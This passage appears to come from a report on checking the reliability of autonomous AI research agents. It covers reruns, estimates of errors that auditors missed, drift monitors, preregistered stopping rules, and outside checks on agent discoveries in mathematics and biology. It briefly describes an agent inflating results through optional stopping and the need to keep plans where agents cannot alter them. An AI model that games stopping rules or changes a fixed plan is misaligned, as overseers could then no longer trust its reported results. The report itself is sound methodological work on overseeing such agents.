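In Rewolinski and colleagues' study, a single run could produce a yes on any of the 11 datasets, including the six that failed at least one check. Five runs settled the result for most datasets, but the three most ambiguous ones needed far more. Asking an agent how stable a result is does not replace the reruns. A supervisor agent read each analysis and predicted how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated only 0.34 with the actual number on real data, and 0.18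 on shuffled data.

Disagreement between runs doesn't always mean the pipeline is faulty, because the question may be ambiguous. When 29 teams of human researchers analysed the soccer data, 76% of their reports supported a yes answer, compared with 86% of the agent's runs.

Repeat runs can also agree on a wrong result. All of CMBAgent's completed supernova runs reported the meaningless expansion rate because they all made the same mistake. If runs share a memory, a later run may also read an earlier one's conclusion and repeat it, so each run needs a fresh copy of the memory from before the study. The number of runs has to be fixed in advance, and the report has to include all of them. Otherwise, repeating the study becomes another way to select favorable results.

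### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two auditors who work separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The first auditor caught 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first catches about 60% of all errors. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the auditors found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain.

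The formula assumes that an error missed by one auditor is no harder than any other for the second one to find. If the auditors share blind spots, the estimate is too low. Suppose a study contains 10 easy errors, which each auditor has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 15% chance of finding. Each auditor finds 9 + 3 = 12 errors on average. They will have about 8.1 easy errors and 0.45 hard ones in common, so the estimate is

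12 × 12 / 8.55 ≈ 17

The study actually contains 30 errors, so the auditors would believe they had missed one or two when they had missed about 15. Errors that neither auditor can see, such as a calibration that only specialists distrust, never affect the estimate.

Two copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and so are different auditors who work from the same poor record. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports that agent auditors missed errors even when they had the research logs, because the relevant evidence was hard to find or distinguish from other material.

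False alarms make the estimate too high. If three of the six errors that only the first auditor reported were false, and two of the four that only the second reported, the estimate would fall from 20 to 9 × 8 / 6 = 12. Someone should therefore confirm the errors before counting them. Auditors with different specialities can also make the estimate too high, because they find few errors in common even when they find most of them. With counts this small, finding 5 matches instead of 6 would raise the estimate from 20 to 24.

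### Signs of drift during a run

The tests described so far check only a pipeline's output. It would be better to detect drift early enough to correct it, but most methods for doing this are only proposals.

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose several safeguards under the name "Agent Cybernetics". They argue that over a long run, intermediate results and error messages crowd out the original task. They would remind the agents of the task at regular intervals, keep an explicit list of current goals, and use "boundary monitors" that trigger new planning when the work is about to leave its permitted region. If the monitors kept raising alarms, a slower process would revise the goal or ask a person. These ideas come from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control systems, not from experiments on research pipelines.

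A simple way to build such a monitor is to set a similarity threshold. Software converts the original question and the current plan into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and raises an alarm when the two lists differ too much. This could miss an important change that alters only a few words, such as from "slower warm-up improves accuracy on new data" to "slower warm-up improves accuracy on the training data", which is a much less interesting claim. It could also raise an alarm when the question has only been sensibly reworded. To choose a threshold, a team would need runs in which people had already marked where the question changed.

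The spread of hypotheses is easier to measure. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of experiments spent on each direction, then

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

gives the effective number of directions. Twenty experiments divided equally among four directions give 4. If 17 of the 20 go to one direction and one to each of the others, the result is about 1.4, although the log still lists four directions. A low number is a reason to look closer, but it can also mean that the agents have found the right idea.

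Teams have already used simpler measures to steer real runs. Amazon's Criticizer intervened when the score stopped improving, and a manager agent in the diamond study banned ideas that kept coming up. Neither team ran a controlled comparison, so the benefit is uncertain.

Fixing hypotheses and stopping rules in advance has a stronger basis in statistics. In the running example, suppose the agent runs each change up to five times, checks the average after each run, and stops as soon as the average passes the 5% threshold for that number of runs. A useless change then has about a 13% chance of passing instead of 5%, and the chance that at least one of the 19 useless changes passes rises from 62% to about 93%. If the agent commits to five runs and tests only the final average, the chance for each useless change stays at 5%.

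The PI in the diamond study set its control measurements in advance this way. The plan has to be stored where the agents can't change it. Agents can still explore other ideas, but they should label the results as exploratory and test them again on new data.

### What an outside check can settle

All these tests are more useful in fields where something outside the pipeline can confirm a result. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) contrasts agents that write software with agents that analyse data. A programming agent can run its program to see whether it works, but an agent analysing biological data can query only data from past experiments, not the biology itself.

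| Field | Outside check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof assistant, which checks every step | Whether the formal statement means what the paper says, and whether it is new |
| Machine learning | New runs on unseen data | Whether the score measures the right thing |
| Astronomy | Independent observations and simulations | Which calibrations and models to trust |
| Molecular biology | Laboratory experiments | What the molecule does in nature |

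Mathematics has the strongest check, because software called a proof assistant can verify each step of a proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira told large groups of agents to make progress on a topic or a whole field, without suggesting any ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and proposed untested laboratory experiments in a sixth. By September 2026, the researchers had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a proof assistant had confirmed several results. They estimated that a full review would take months.

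The confirmed proofs are correct whatever mistakes the agents made on the way. The evidence for the other results depends on how much the researchers have checked and how they chose what to check, and the results they have not yet reviewed may be less reliable. A formal check can follow a discovery quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, and how formalising and checking the proof took another 17 hours.

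Questions in biology can rarely be answered so quickly. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) is Anthropic's own account of a search by about 950 agents, which the company announced in September 2026. The agents searched 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found a family of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene is next to a partner gene and a series of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long.

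*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 21.5-hour search by AI agents, with no human input after the initial brief. One agent did each task and a second reviewed it. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to people. An agent found the new family during a side investigation, when it noticed the repeats "by eye" while reading raw DNA, then counted them and compared them with known systems.

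The claims in this result need different checks. Anyone with the DNA sequence can count the repeats. Laboratory tests confirmed that cells produce separate short RNAs from the array. But the team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the system's function as unknown. Some biologists objected to the comparison with CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing. One argued that finding an odd gene beside a cluster of repeats is often the easy part, according to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026).

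The repeats can be real without being a new discovery. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a scientist at the University of Copenhagen said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the finding matched their work. This does not establish that the agents used that research. A laboratory experiment can't show whether they did, because the enzyme would behave the same way whoever found it first. Someone would have to trace what the model had learned in training and what the agents read during the search.
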